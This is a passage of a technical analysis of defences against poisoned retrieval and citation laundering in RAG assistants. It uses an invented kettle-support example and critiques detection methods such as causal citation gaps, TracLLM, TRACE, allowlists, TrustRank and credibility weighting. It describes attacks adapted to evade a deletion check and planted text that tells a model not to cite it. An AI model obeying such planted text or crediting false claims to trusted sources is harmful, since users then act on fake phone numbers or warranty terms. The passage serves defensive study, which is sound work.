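
To see whether a source influenced an answer, a tester can delete it, run the model again and compare. Guo defines the influence of source $S_i$ as

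$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid Q, S)$ stands for the probabilities the model gives to possible answers to question $Q$ when it has all the sources $S$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Guo sums it over the words of the answer, excluding the citation markers.

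The *causal citation gap* compares the most influential source with the cited source, $S_b$:

$$\mathrm{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence.

Take the kettle answer that credits the forum post's "five years" to the magazine, with Tarnwick's correct page also among the sources. To keep the sum short, suppose that "two years" and "five years" are the only possible answers. With all three sources the model gives "five years" a probability of 80%. The other figures are also invented:

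| Deleted source | Probability of "five years" afterwards | Influence $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 5% | 1.91 |
| Tarnwick's page | 95% | 0.14 |
| Magazine review | 78% | 0.001 |

For the forum post, the calculation is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.95) = 1.91$. The magazine had almost no influence, so the gap is also about 1.91 and the citation is suspect. If the answer had cited the forum post, the gap would be zero, even though the answer would still be wrong.

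Tarnwick's page gets a positive score even though it contradicts the answer, because the measure records how far the probabilities moved but not in which direction. If the reseller posts twice, deleting either post changes little because the other still gives "five years", so both score close to zero. Tarnwick's page could then get the highest score, and a system that automatically deletes the most influential source would delete the only correct one.

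A second measure avoids the problem of direction by following the false answer alone:

$$\Delta_i^{y^*} = \log p(y^* \mid Q, S) - \log p(y^* \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})$$

(Guo's printed formula has the opposite sign, but the paper's description and results match this one.) In the kettle example, the measure is 2.77 for the forum post and −0.17 for Tarnwick's page. The tester has to know which answer is false, so the measure suits tests with planted sources better than live traffic.

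### Only five of the thirteen passed the causal test

Guo's abstract reports that deletion confirmed the attacker's source as the cause "in every measured case". That result covers up to 20 wrong answers for each of the simpler attacks, scored with the second measure, and leaves out the hybrid attack. When Guo applied the first measure to the laundered answers, the results were much less clear:

| Attack on the reference model | Laundered answers per 100 questions | Attacker's source had the most influence |
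|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 6 | 2 |
| Open instructions | 13 | 8 |
| Hybrid | 13 | 5 |
| Hybrid, adapted to the deletion check | 21 | 5 |

Only 5 of the 13 hybrid cases were therefore causal laundering by Guo's definition, which lowers the rate from 13% to 5%. Guo treats the lower rate as the main one. It is very uncertain, since finding 5 out of 13 is consistent with a true share of hybrid cases anywhere from about 14% to 68%.

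In seven of the other eight cases, the cited source had the most influence, and Guo calls those citations honest. A reader would be unlikely to agree, because the cited page still contains no evidence for the answer. The planted source also caused at least 12 of the 13 laundered answers, in the everyday sense that they would not have appeared without it. Without the planted source, the model gave the attacker's answer to only one question in 100.

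Guo's explanation is that a planted passage that reads like ordinary reference text leads the model to use the trusted source as well. The measure also ignores whether the probabilities rise or fall, which may have contributed. $S_b$ contains evidence for the correct answer, so deleting it can change the probabilities a lot by making the false answer *more* likely, as deleting Tarnwick's page did. The second measure could distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it for the hybrid attack.

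### Three ways to catch a laundered citation

#### Filtering out odd text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Clumsy or machine-optimized text tends to have a high score, so some defences discard documents above a threshold. Guo measured a score of 10.3 for clean text. The simpler attacks that use stock sentences scored 23 to 183, so a filter would remove them easily, but the passages written by a language model scored only 12.2.

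The paper bases its claim that filtering fails on that score of 12.2. But passages in the hybrid attack, which had also passed the attacker's trial runs and carried the added marker, scored 14.7. Guo counts this as within the natural range, but the top of that range is the attack's own score. The paper doesn't report how widely the scores of clean documents vary, which we would need to know to settle the matter. The conclusion is still plausible, because fluent prose about a kettle is easy for a model to predict whether or not it is true.

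#### Checking whether the cited page supports the claim

In a support check, a second language model reads each claim with the cited source and judges whether the source supports it. In a laundered answer, the cited source by definition doesn't support the claim, so a perfect checker would catch every case. Guo's checker caught 11 of the 13 hybrid cases. This result is hard to reconcile with the caption of the paper's attack diagram, according to which the laundered citation passes any check of the cited source.

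However, the checker wrongly rejected the citations in 29 of 49 answers (59%) when there was no attack. Many of these errors came from sentences that name a source but make no claim to check. Skipping such sentences would let the hybrid attack through, because it adds a sentence of that kind. A checker could instead read each one together with the claim before it, but Guo didn't test this.

The 59% probably overstates the problem. Guo counts every citation in the clean run as legitimate, but the model answered only 46% of those questions correctly, so some of the rejected citations may have been bad. The questions also combine facts from several sources, and a strict checker will reject a page that supports only half of a claim.

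#### Deleting each source

Guo's own defence calculates the causal citation gap for every answer that has a citation. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system deletes the most influential source and writes the answer again. Guo sets the threshold so that about 95% of clean answers don't exceed it. For the reference model on MultiModalQA, the threshold is zero.

| Check, hybrid attack | Laundered answers caught | False alarms | Cost |
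|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | 11 of 13 | 29 of 49 clean answers with citations | One judgement per claim and cited source |
| Deletion, every source | 6 of 13 | 7 of 46 answers with citations, under attack | Four runs of the model for three sources |
| Deletion, shortened | 5 of 13 | 7 of 46 answers with citations, under attack | Three or four runs |

Guo reports that the deletion check had a recall (the share of laundered answers caught) of 0.462 and a false-positive rate of 0.152. The false-positive rate matches seven false alarms among 46 answers, but those 46 include the 13 laundered ones. Among the 33 answers that weren't laundered, the rate would be 21%.

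The defence lowered hybrid laundering from 13% to 7%, and laundering by open instructions from 13% to 3%, without making clean answers less accurate. It restored the correct answer in about 40% of the flagged cases. In the rest, the user would still get a wrong answer or none.

On a live system, where attacks are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 answers are laundered. The check would catch about five of them, but with a threshold that 5% of clean answers exceed, it would also raise as many as 500 false alarms. Rewriting those clean answers would take computing time and remove useful sources, but asking staff to read them all would be worse.

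The threshold also has to be set separately for each model. On HotpotQA, the threshold for the reference model was 0.206, and the check still caught about half of the laundered answers. For Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the 95% level on clean questions was 101.8 and 14.7 respectively, because these models often cite a source other than the most influential one even when there is no attack. The check caught nothing with thresholds that high, and with a threshold of zero it had false-positive rates of 28% to 45%. The method therefore works best on models whose citations were already fairly trustworthy.

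### An attacker who knows about the deletion check

Guo then adapted the attack to this defence by having the planted passage also quote the opening sentence of the trusted source. This makes the model rely more on the trusted source, which should narrow the gap between its reliance on the two sources.

The change slightly reduced the share of wrong answers, from 68% to 59%. But the model cited the trusted source in 40% of answers, up from 25%, and laundering rose from 13% to 21%. The deletion check caught about the same share of laundered answers as before, 43%, so the new attack was no harder to detect. After the defence had run, 12% of all questions still had a laundered answer.

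That 12% is almost the same as the 13% that the original attack achieved with no defence. Guo says that the defence makes the attack substantially harder, but copying one sentence from a public page takes almost no effort.

### Where the experiment favours the attacker

Guo's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody else has published a replication. All six models are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and larger models could be more or less vulnerable. A laundering rate of 13 in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 21%, and Guo warns against trusting differences of a few points. The causal counts come from one model and one question set.

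The order of the sources is a bigger problem. Under the paper's threat model, the attacker can't reorder them, yet the main attack puts the trusted source second and the planted one last. Guo replies that attackers can often influence the order indirectly, for example through titles or dates, or by choosing which page to blame. But in Guo's own retrieval test, the planted passages reached the top five for 97% of questions and came first, rather than last, for 44%. That test also used only about 500 documents, whereas *PoisonedRAG* used millions.

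The added marker has a similar weakness. To name the trusted source as "S2", the attacker has to know that it will be second on the list, and real systems renumber their sources for each question. An operator can make the label harder to guess by randomizing it, and can also remove anything that looks like a citation marker from the retrieved text. Both measures are easy to add and follow from how the attack works, but Guo tested neither. They also wouldn't stop a model from citing its usual trusted source for a false claim.

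### Finding the responsible document afterwards

After a customer complains, the team knows the answer was wrong and can spend minutes rather than seconds finding the cause. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to do this. They planted five texts per question using the *PoisonedRAG* attack, gave Llama-3.1-8B 50 retrieved texts, and used each method to identify the five texts most responsible for the false answer.

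| Method | Share of named texts that were planted, on three question sets | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite the responsible texts | 74%, 68%, 61% | Under 1 second |
| Delete one text at a time | 24%, 27%, 34% | 19–33 seconds |
| Give the model one text at a time | 87%, 77%, 75% | About 2 seconds |
| Shapley values | 82%, 75%, 71% | 108–152 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89%, 80%, 78% | 96–144 seconds |

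Deleting one text at a time works badly when any one of five planted texts is enough to produce the false answer, as in the kettle example. Removing one then changes almost nothing.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, solve this by adding the texts in random order and recording how much each one raises the probability of the answer when it arrives:

$$\phi(T_i) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[v(R \cup \{T_i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

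$R$ is the set of texts that came before $T_i$, and $v(R)$ is the probability of the false answer given those texts. If two forum posts are each enough to produce "five years", whichever comes first gets all the credit. Averaged over many orders, each post scores about one half. Deleting the posts one at a time would give both a score of zero.

This takes many runs when there are many texts, so TracLLM searches in stages. It divides the texts into a few groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits those in half, and repeats until each group contains one text. It also averages only the largest fifth of each text's contributions, because a text that completes a chain of reasoning contributes nothing in the orders where the rest of the chain is missing.

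A much simpler method, giving the model one text at a time, took about two seconds and came within two or three points of TracLLM. A system that has the model answer from each source separately before combining the answers would already have these results. TracLLM was clearly better when the attacker planted only one text, which it found in 92% of cases, compared with 78% for the simpler method. It was also clearly better when two planted texts worked only in combination, finding 91% of them, compared with 36%.

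Both methods always name five texts, so when only one text was planted, at least four of the named texts were not. Staff should therefore read the named texts before removing any permanently. Removing them all does stop most attacks. With three planted texts on Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% without any attack. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the search finds every text responsible for the false answer. The proof assumes that the false answer appears either whenever any one of these texts is present or only when all of them are.

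Asking a stronger model, GPT-4o, to cite the texts responsible for the answer worked about as well as TracLLM, scoring 88%, 88% and 77% on the three question sets. But when the researchers added an instruction to the planted texts telling the model not to cite them, the scores fell to 50%, 55% and 37%. A model's own citations are poor evidence in an investigation because an attacker can influence them too.

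### Looking for a repeated answer before replying

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, which checks for planted answers before the model replies. For each retrieved document, TRACE finds the words with the most influence on the probability that the model begins its answer with a fixed phrase. It measures influence by the gradient, which is how much that probability changes when a word's vector changes slightly. It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same influential phrase appears in several documents, TRACE repeats the calculation for that phrase and raises an alert if influential words still recur across documents.

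TRACE takes about one to nine seconds per question and often also reveals the attacker's answer. The paper reports that it detects more than 90% of attacks for nearly all models and that tuning can bring the false-positive rate below 10%, but these results come from different settings. With one balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean retrievals.

TRACE detects when passages agree on an answer, but not whether that answer is true. When Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. Tarnwick would have this problem constantly, because its real support number appears on many of its own pages. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only for a first screening, and warn that false alerts will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. They also exclude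 attacks that plant a single document, so nobody has shown that TRACE would detect Guo's attack.

### Checks for the support assistant

For answers about contact details, Tarnwick can check support without a language model by using ordinary software to search the cited page for the phone number. An answer that credits the scammer's number to the help page will fail because the number isn't on that page. Correct answers won't be flagged as long as the software can handle differences in spacing and country codes. The check won't catch the 42 answers that cited the forum post, because that post contains the scammer's number.

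The team should also save the exact text, order and labels of the sources behind each answer, because a scammer may edit or delete the post before anyone investigates. When a customer reports a false number, the team can rerun the question with each saved source alone and note which ones produce the number. It can then remove all of those sources at once and rerun the question with the rest. If the false number still appears, the remaining sources may be producing it in combination, or the model may have learned it in training.

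## Choosing sources by publisher and provenance

Support checks and deletion tests examine an answer after the model writes it. A source-selection policy applies earlier, when the system decides which retrieved documents the model may use and cite, and how much weight to give each. Most such policies assess a page by its publisher, which is often more informative than its text, because "the K2 has a five-year warranty" reads the same whether Tarnwick or a reseller wrote it.

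### Lists of allowed and blocked domains

A system with an allowlist can use pages only from the listed domains, while one with a blocklist can use pages from any domain that isn't listed. Both methods need only a list and someone to maintain it.

A blocklist stops only the attackers that somebody has already noticed, and registering a new domain is cheap. When some chatbots stopped citing the Pravda network, they repeated false Russian claims from other propaganda sites instead. Blocking also came late for the two cloned shops, which OpenAI removed from its search index after they had appeared in shopping results.

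An allowlist keeps out new domains, including honest ones that nobody thought to add. If a repairer in a small town has written the only good page on replacing the K2's lid hinge, an assistant limited to manufacturers and national magazines will never retrieve it. An allowlist may also exclude sources in languages other than English. Mochizuki and colleagues cite several studies in which generative search engines preferred English content, so an operator who builds the list from the sites these engines already cite would make that preference permanent.

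A repair business, however small, is the primary source for its own address, opening hours and prices. A rule that accepts any business's own site as a source for such facts admits small publishers without anyone having to rate them. The system must then identify which site really belongs to the business, and attackers will try to pass off fake sites as the real one.

Attackers can get round an allowlist in several ways, some of which depend on how the system matches addresses. If the system only checks whether the address contains Tarnwick's name, it will accept a scammer's domain that includes the name. It should compare the whole registered domain after following any redirects. Google warns in its spam policies that a hacked site may redirect people who arrive from search results but show the normal page to anyone who types in the address. Staff who open the link to investigate a complaint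 may therefore see nothing wrong.

Other attackers get their text onto a domain that belongs on the list, as in the cases of Tarnwick's customer forum and the university share drive with the scam PDF. The remedy is to list only the sections of a domain that staff alone can edit. A domain can also change hands. Google's examples of expired-domain abuse include casino content on a former elementary school's site and affiliate content on a site that a government agency used to run. The list should therefore record who registered each domain, and the system should suspend an entry when the registrant changes.

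None of this helps much when someone hacks a listed site. Google notes that hackers can add new pages without leaving signs of a break-in on the existing ones. For the few answers that could do serious harm, Tarnwick can list single pages and compare each with the version staff last approved. This is easy for one page of phone numbers but would be far too much work for the whole web.

### Google's rules on manipulating AI answers

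An operator that relies on another company's search index also depends on that company's spam rules. Google's policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", alongside attempts to manipulate rankings. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it added no new rules, but clarified that the existing ones apply to Google's AI answers. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners who want to appear in those answers, so it evidently doesn't object to optimization as such.

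A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Several of the rules match the attacks in Tarnwick's threat model:

| What the attacker does | Google's rule | Where the rule is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a false support number or imitates an official support site | Scam and fraud | Google relies on automated systems to find such pages |
| Posts in forums, comments on blogs or uploads files | User-generated spam | Site owners often don't know the spam is there |
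| Buys an expired domain | Expired domain abuse | It covers content of little or no value, which a well-written false page may not appear to be |
| Breaks into a site | Hacked content | The break-in may be hard even for the owner to see |
| Publishes the same material on many sites | Scaled content abuse | Google has to discover that the sites belong together |
| Places a page on a trusted site to borrow its ranking | Site reputation policy | Since 30 August 2026, penalties no longer affect results in the European Economic Area |

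Google's scam rule mentions fake contact information, so the numbers in the Dark Sourcery campaign break it. Google's vulnerability reward programme doesn't cover them, but people can report such pages through a separate search quality form. Google says it uses these reports to improve its automated detection, but it doesn't promise to act on the reported page.

The site reputation policy also explains how trust passes from a domain to a planted page. Google generally presumes that each page, including a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. Without some presumption like this, Tarnwick's new recall notice would start with no standing. But a page that an attacker plants on a good domain gets the same benefit.

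When Google's reviewers suspect that a third party is exploiting a site in this way, they ask whether the page matches the rest of the site in appearance and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. None of these signs is decisive alone. In one of Google's examples, a well-known business publication hosts an article with links to a CBD oil shop. The article names no author or editor, can't be reached from the site's menus, and duplicates text from a marketplace. Tarnwick could use the same questions when deciding which sections of a site to list, though an attacker who can edit the page can easily add an author's name and copy the house style.

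The policy also exempts sites meant to carry user content, such as forums, so a planted comment on Reddit has to be caught as user-generated spam. In the WARP experiments, such a comment needed only about 13 words.

Strict enforcement can hurt honest publishers too. The European Commission's monitoring found that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners, according to Euronext's *Google changes spam policy EU avert antitrust fine*, and a Commission spokesman said the policy had "unfairly penalised publishers". Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual penalties now affect only searches made outside the EEA. For users inside it, Google may instead separate the suspect section from the rest of the site, though not automatically, so that over time each part ranks on its own merits. The same planted page could therefore rank differently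 inside and outside the EEA. Google's AI answers presumably draw on different pages in the two areas as well, so an auditor should ask the same questions from both.

### Trust that spreads along links

Search engines had to choose among unknown publishers long before language models did. Staff can check a few hundred sites but not the whole web. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed having an expert check a small set of seed pages, then having a program follow links from them to find other pages that are probably good. The method depends on reputable pages seldom linking to spam.

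TrustRank adapts PageRank, the link-based score that made Google's name. In both, a page receives a share of the score of every page that links to it:

$$t_i = \alpha \sum_{j \to i} \frac{t_j}{o_j} + (1-\alpha)\, d_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the score of page $i$, the sum runs over the pages $j$ that link to it, and $o_j$ is the number of links on page $j$. The factor $\alpha$, often 0.85, reduces the score passed on at each link. The methods differ in $d_i$, the score a page gets regardless of links. PageRank gives every page the same small $d_i$, while TrustRank gives a nonzero $d_i$ only to the approved seeds.

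Trust falls quickly as pages get further from the seeds. Suppose an expert approves a consumer magazine, which then has a trust of 1 and links to five sites. Each receives $0.85 / 5 = 0.17$. If one is a hobbyist's blog that links to 17 others, each of those receives $0.17 \times 0.85 / 17 = 0.0085$ from the blog.

A link farm is a group of pages created to raise another page's score by linking to it. Suppose an attacker sets up 1,000 pages that link only to a target, and the target links back to all of them. Under PageRank, each farm page contributes its small starting score to the target, and part of the target's own score returns to it through the farm pages. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the target gets about 3,070 times the score of a page with no incoming links. A farm of 2,000 pages would roughly double that.

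Under TrustRank, the farm pages start with zero trust, so they have none to pass on, however many there are. The attacker needs at least one link from outside the farm. If a good site's link gives the target an amount of trust $x$, the loop between the target and its farm can raise this to $x / (1 - 0.85^2)$, or about $3.6x$, but adding more pages doesn't raise it further. The attacker therefore has to obtain a few good links instead of thousands of worthless ones.

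Attackers can still get good links, though. Google's list of link spam includes paying for links, sending someone a free product in exchange for one, placing them in forum comments and signatures, and hiding them in widgets that many sites install. A forum can counter link spam by marking its users' links with the "nofollow" attribute, which Google also accepts on paid links. An attacker who hacks a trusted site or buys an expired domain can acquire its old links all at once.

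Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on pages indexed by AltaVista, then a major search engine. Fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web, according to the abstract in Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. Such a small number is encouraging for operators without a large staff. But spammers in 2004 wanted visitors, so their pages had to rank on their own. A comment on a popular Reddit thread needs no links of its own because the thread already has them. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, warns that no universal method can detect every kind of search spam.

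The choice of seeds also favours established publishers. Most honest new sites have few inbound links, and a subject can score poorly if no seed links into it. A kettle repairers' association might have excellent pages and still receive no score if the seeds are all newspapers and universities. An operator can add seeds for each subject and language it serves, but each new seed is another site where an attacker could get a link.

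### Scoring how authoritative a page looks

A newer approach, AuthGR, from the paper *From Relevance to Authority* (Lee, Back and colleagues, 2026), computes an authority score for web pages. According to Mochizuki and Noguchi, a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, evaluates the page's wording and a screenshot of it, considering layout quality, design and the amount of advertising. The system then favors high-scoring pages when it cites.

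These inputs are easy to get. The system can score a page it has never seen before without knowing who links to it, so a new or little-known publisher can in principle do well. But the scammer with a professional-looking template may score higher than the repairer who gives good advice on a home-made site from 2009.

Mochizuki and Noguchi object that an attacker can improve anything a content-based score measures and still publish a false claim. They point to Doppelganger, which by their account involved more than 700 fake news sites. They didn't test AuthGR on any of these clones, but their argument is still strong. A faithful copy of a news site has the same layout, typefaces and amount of advertising as the original, so any part of the score that depends on design must be almost the same for both.

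A cloned site has a different address and registration record from the original. After the system has checked those, a score for appearance might still be useful. Used alone, the score can distinguish a newspaper from a careless scammer's site, but it can't detect a clone made with care.

Another option is to ask a language model whether a source is authoritative. *AuthorityBench* (2026) measures how well models do this for RAG. A model's training data will include a great deal about a national newspaper and probably nothing about the repairer. If the model rates unfamiliar sources as untrustworthy, the system will again exclude small publishers.

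### Credibility weights in generation

Lists and rankings determine which pages the model gets. With credibility weighting, the model may still get a doubtful page but should rely on it less. *AuthorityBench* cites several such methods. One, CrAM (credibility-aware attention modification), changes the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the input affects the next word. Another trains the model to consider credibility as it writes. Both methods need a credibility score for every document.

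A simplified version of the calculation shows what weighting can do. Let $a_i$ be the share of the model's attention that goes to document $i$, and $c_i$ its credibility from 0 to 1. The new share is

$$a_i' = \frac{c_i\, a_i}{\sum_j c_j\, a_j}$$

Real models have many layers with separate attention weights, so a single share per document is only a rough picture. With invented numbers for the kettle question:

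| Document | Attention before | Credibility | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller's forum post | 50% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Tarnwick's warranty page | 30% | 1.0 | 52% |
| Consumer magazine's review | 20% | 0.9 | 31% |

The forum post drops from first place to last, as the defender wants. But the reseller can make up for each post's low score by posting many times. If his posts together attract 80% of the attention, with 12% left for Tarnwick and 8% for the magazine, the weighting reduces their share only to about 45%.

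The formula also fails in a data void, where Tarnwick needs it most. When every retrieved page has a credibility of 0.2, as might happen with a discontinued kettle, the scores cancel out because the weights are relative, and the attention stays the same. The system also needs an absolute credibility limit below which it declines to answer.

A system can get credibility scores from publisher categories, from a model's judgement, or from how often each source agreed with the others on earlier questions. The last method needs no list of good publishers and can identify a small site as reliable. If two answers are possible and the sources err independently, the best voting weight for a source that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes eight of the weaker sources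 agreeing with each other to outvote the stronger one.

An attacker can easily open eight forum accounts, which the formula counts as eight independent sources. A more patient attacker can run an accurate site about kettles for a year, earn a high credibility score, and then replace one phone number with a false one. The origin of the scores therefore matters when judging a published result. An experiment that supplies correct scores tests whether the model follows them, but not whether anyone could have obtained those scores during an attack.

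### Target shares for each kind of source

Mochizuki and colleagues propose setting the balance openly. An operator would write a manifest of target proportions for citations from each kind of publisher, for each subject and task, then evaluate the system's answers against it. They also want users to be able to shift the balance between primary and secondary sources.

For questions about what a political party stands for, they consider a larger share of primary sources desirable because it leaves less room for malicious content. They don't recommend this for every question, because organizations tend to present themselves too favourably. Someone who asks whether a product is good, for example, needs other people's reviews as well as the maker's site.

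A publisher's own website is the best source for facts the publisher decides, such as Tarnwick's support number or warranty length, but not for facts it would like people to believe, such as that the K2 doesn't leak. Some questions fall in between. If Tarnwick shortened its warranty last month, its website is the best source for today's terms, but an archived copy may be better for a customer who bought a kettle last year, because the company has an interest in how people remember the old terms.

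A manifest for Tarnwick's assistant might start like this (the targets are invented):

| Question | Tarnwick's staff-edited pages | Government and academic | Edited media and other companies | Forums and personal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support number | 100% | None | None | None |
| Current warranty | At least 60% | No limit | At most 40% | None |
| Safety of a damaged kettle | At least 20% | At least 40% | At most 40% | None |
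| Descaling | No minimum | No limit | No limit | At most 40% |

The proposal as written evaluates answers. To apply it before the model writes an answer, the system would reserve places for each kind of source among the pages it gives the model. Both uses require reliable publisher labels and suitable pages. Mochizuki and colleagues point out that a question about a party's position on inflation may also lead to searches on consumption tax, fuel subsidies and wages, and if the party's site covers only inflation, other publishers will fill the rest. A warranty question might likewise lead to searches about lost receipts or second-hand kettles. Unless Tarnwick published something on both, the system could reach 60% only by adding official pages that don't help.

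An answer can meet the target and still be unsafe. If it cites Tarnwick four times and the forum once, its primary share is 80%, but the forum may have supplied the only number the customer reads. An attacker can also move up a category, since a reseller who registers a shop's domain can pass for a medium-barrier company.

If an operator measures the shares only from citations, citation laundering makes them look better. When the model takes "five years" from the forum post but credits it to the magazine, the answer has one more citation to an edited source and one fewer to a forum. The shares should therefore also cover the pages the model received, which Tarnwick can log.

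User control also needs an exception. A shopper who distrusts manufacturers might choose independent sources only. This is sensible for reviews, but it would exclude the one page certain to have the right support number. Tarnwick should ignore the setting for facts that it alone decides.

### What a signature proves

All of these policies depend on knowing who published a page. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest that digital certificates might help a system identify primary sources, but they don't build or test such a method. They mention Originator Profile, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and verifiable credentials. Originator Profile is a project by Japanese companies including the *Asahi Shimbun*, Kyodo News and the telecoms group NTT. C2PA's standard attaches a signed record of origin and edits to files such as photographs and videos. Verifiable credentials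 are a W3C format for digitally signed statements. W3C, a web-standards body, adopted version 2.0 of the format in May 2025.

The basic mechanism is the same in each case. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a private key that only the publisher should have. Changing a single character of the content changes the fingerprint. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate issued by another organization links that public key to a name.

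A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact content and that nobody has changed it since. If the certificate issuer properly checked the applicant's identity, the signature also shows whose key it was. This would help against cloned websites, because the people who copied Russell & Bromley's photographs and prices couldn't sign a new page without the company's private key.

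A signature doesn't show that the content is true. The reseller can sign his five-year claim under his own name, and every check will pass. Tarnwick's old warranty page would also stay validly signed after the terms changed. The same problem affects phone numbers, because anyone can republish an old signed page that lists a number the company has since given up. A system should require a recent date or an expiry date inside the signed text.

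Who signs the text also matters. If a newspaper's software automatically signs everything on its site, including readers' comments and advertisers' pages, the signature shows only that the text passed through that software. A hacker who gets into the publishing system may be able to have a false page signed without seeing the key. Similarly, the encrypted web connection that browsers already check shows only that the visitor has reached the owner of the domain in the address bar, and the owner of a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it.

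Attackers can also leave the signature out. As long as most honest pages are unsigned, a system can't treat unsigned pages as suspicious without discarding most of the web, starting with small publishers that have no technical staff. For now, signatures are more useful when a system requires them only for certain kinds of information. If Tarnwick signs its contact page, its assistant can require a valid signature for phone numbers and still accept unsigned pages about descaling.

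The signature covers the original page, but the model in a RAG system usually receives extracted text or a summary, which doesn't match the fingerprint. So the system has to check the signature when it fetches the page and keep the publisher's verified name attached to the text from then on. Even then, the signature can't show that the model used the page for the sentence that cites it.

### Trading relevance against risk

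A ranking can combine several of these signals in one number. The following formula is an illustration, not a tested method:

$$\text{score}_i = r_i - \lambda\, p_i$$

Here $r_i$ is how relevant page $i$ is to the question, from 0 to 1, and $p_i$ is the estimated chance that the page is poisoned. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much relevance the operator will give up for safety. Suppose the assistant must choose three of five pages about the K2's warranty, with $\lambda = 1$:

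| Page | Relevance | Estimated risk | Score | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick's warranty page | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Online retailer's product page | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Small shop's product page | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Reseller's forum post | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Voucher site | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | No |

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the three chosen pages is poisoned is

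$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.90) \approx 0.127$$

or about 13%. With relevance alone, the system would have taken the forum post in place of the small shop, and the chance would have been about 42%. Even the safer choice is riskier than it looks, because three pages that each seem acceptable add up to a one-in-eight chance of at least one bad one. Without the small shop it would be 3%.

The estimated risks are the weakest part of the calculation. The team has to guess them, because neither a barrier grade nor Tarnwick's injection tests give the probability that a given page is poisoned. The tests measure what happens after someone has planted a page. Small changes in the guesses can reverse the choice. If the team guesses a risk of 0.40 for the forum post, the small shop replaces it once $\lambda$ is greater than 0.67. With a guess of 0.20, $\lambda$ has to be greater than 2.

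The rule also takes three pages even if all of them are bad. For a discontinued kettle, the forum post and the voucher site might be the only results, and the rule would accept both. If it rejected any page with a risk above, say, 0.15, the assistant would have nothing to read and could refer the customer to a person.

The 13% also depends on the three pages being independent. Suppose one reseller owns both the online retailer and the small shop, and copies the same product description to both sites. The retailer's page then has a risk of 0.10 instead of 0.02, the same as the shop's, and if one page is poisoned, so is the other.

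| Number of poisoned pages among the three | Separate owners | The two shops share an owner |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| At least two | 0.3% | 10% |
| All three | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Because the two pages are now poisoned together, the chance of at least one poisoned page falls slightly, even though the retailer's risk has risen fivefold. But the chance that most of the sources are poisoned rises about thirtyfold. In one case out of ten, the model would read two pages that agree on "five years" and one, from Tarnwick, that gives "two", and a reader would take the agreement as confirmation.

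Pages with different owners may also get their information from the same place. Shops may copy product details from the same supplier, and newspapers may print the same agency report. A system can look for shared registration details or long passages of identical text and count such pages as one source. It will miss some of them, since owners can hide their registration details behind a privacy service and a language model can reword a copied paragraph in seconds.

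## Limiting what any one source can do to the answer

A source-selection policy will sometimes let a poisoned page through, for example when an attacker comments on a popular thread or breaks into an allowlisted site. Several defences are therefore designed to stop bad pages from determining the answer even when the model reads them. Most look for agreement among the pages, and the simplest method is a vote.

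### A vote among ten pages

Suppose a system fetches ten pages to answer a question about the K2's warranty. The reseller planted three of them, which all give "five years". Of the seven honest pages, four give the correct "two years" and three don't mention the warranty. If the model answers from each page separately and the system counts the answers, "two years" wins by four votes to three.

The margin is small because unpoisoned pages that don't answer the question add no votes, and Zhang and colleagues found that such pages are common in ordinary results.

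A fourth planted page would replace an honest one. If that honest page had given no answer, the vote would be tied, and if it had given "two years", the reseller would win.

To make extra pages less useful to an attacker, the operator could count all pages with the same owner as one voice. Say that two of the four honest pages belong to Tarnwick and two belong to separate shops:

| Situation | Votes for "two years" | Votes for "five years" |
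|---|---|---|
| Three planted pages, one vote per page | 4 | 3 |
| Four planted pages, after displacing a page with no answer | 4 | 4 |
| Four planted pages, after displacing a page with the right answer | 3 | 4 |
| Four planted pages that displaced no right answer, one vote per owner, all owners known | 3 | 1 |
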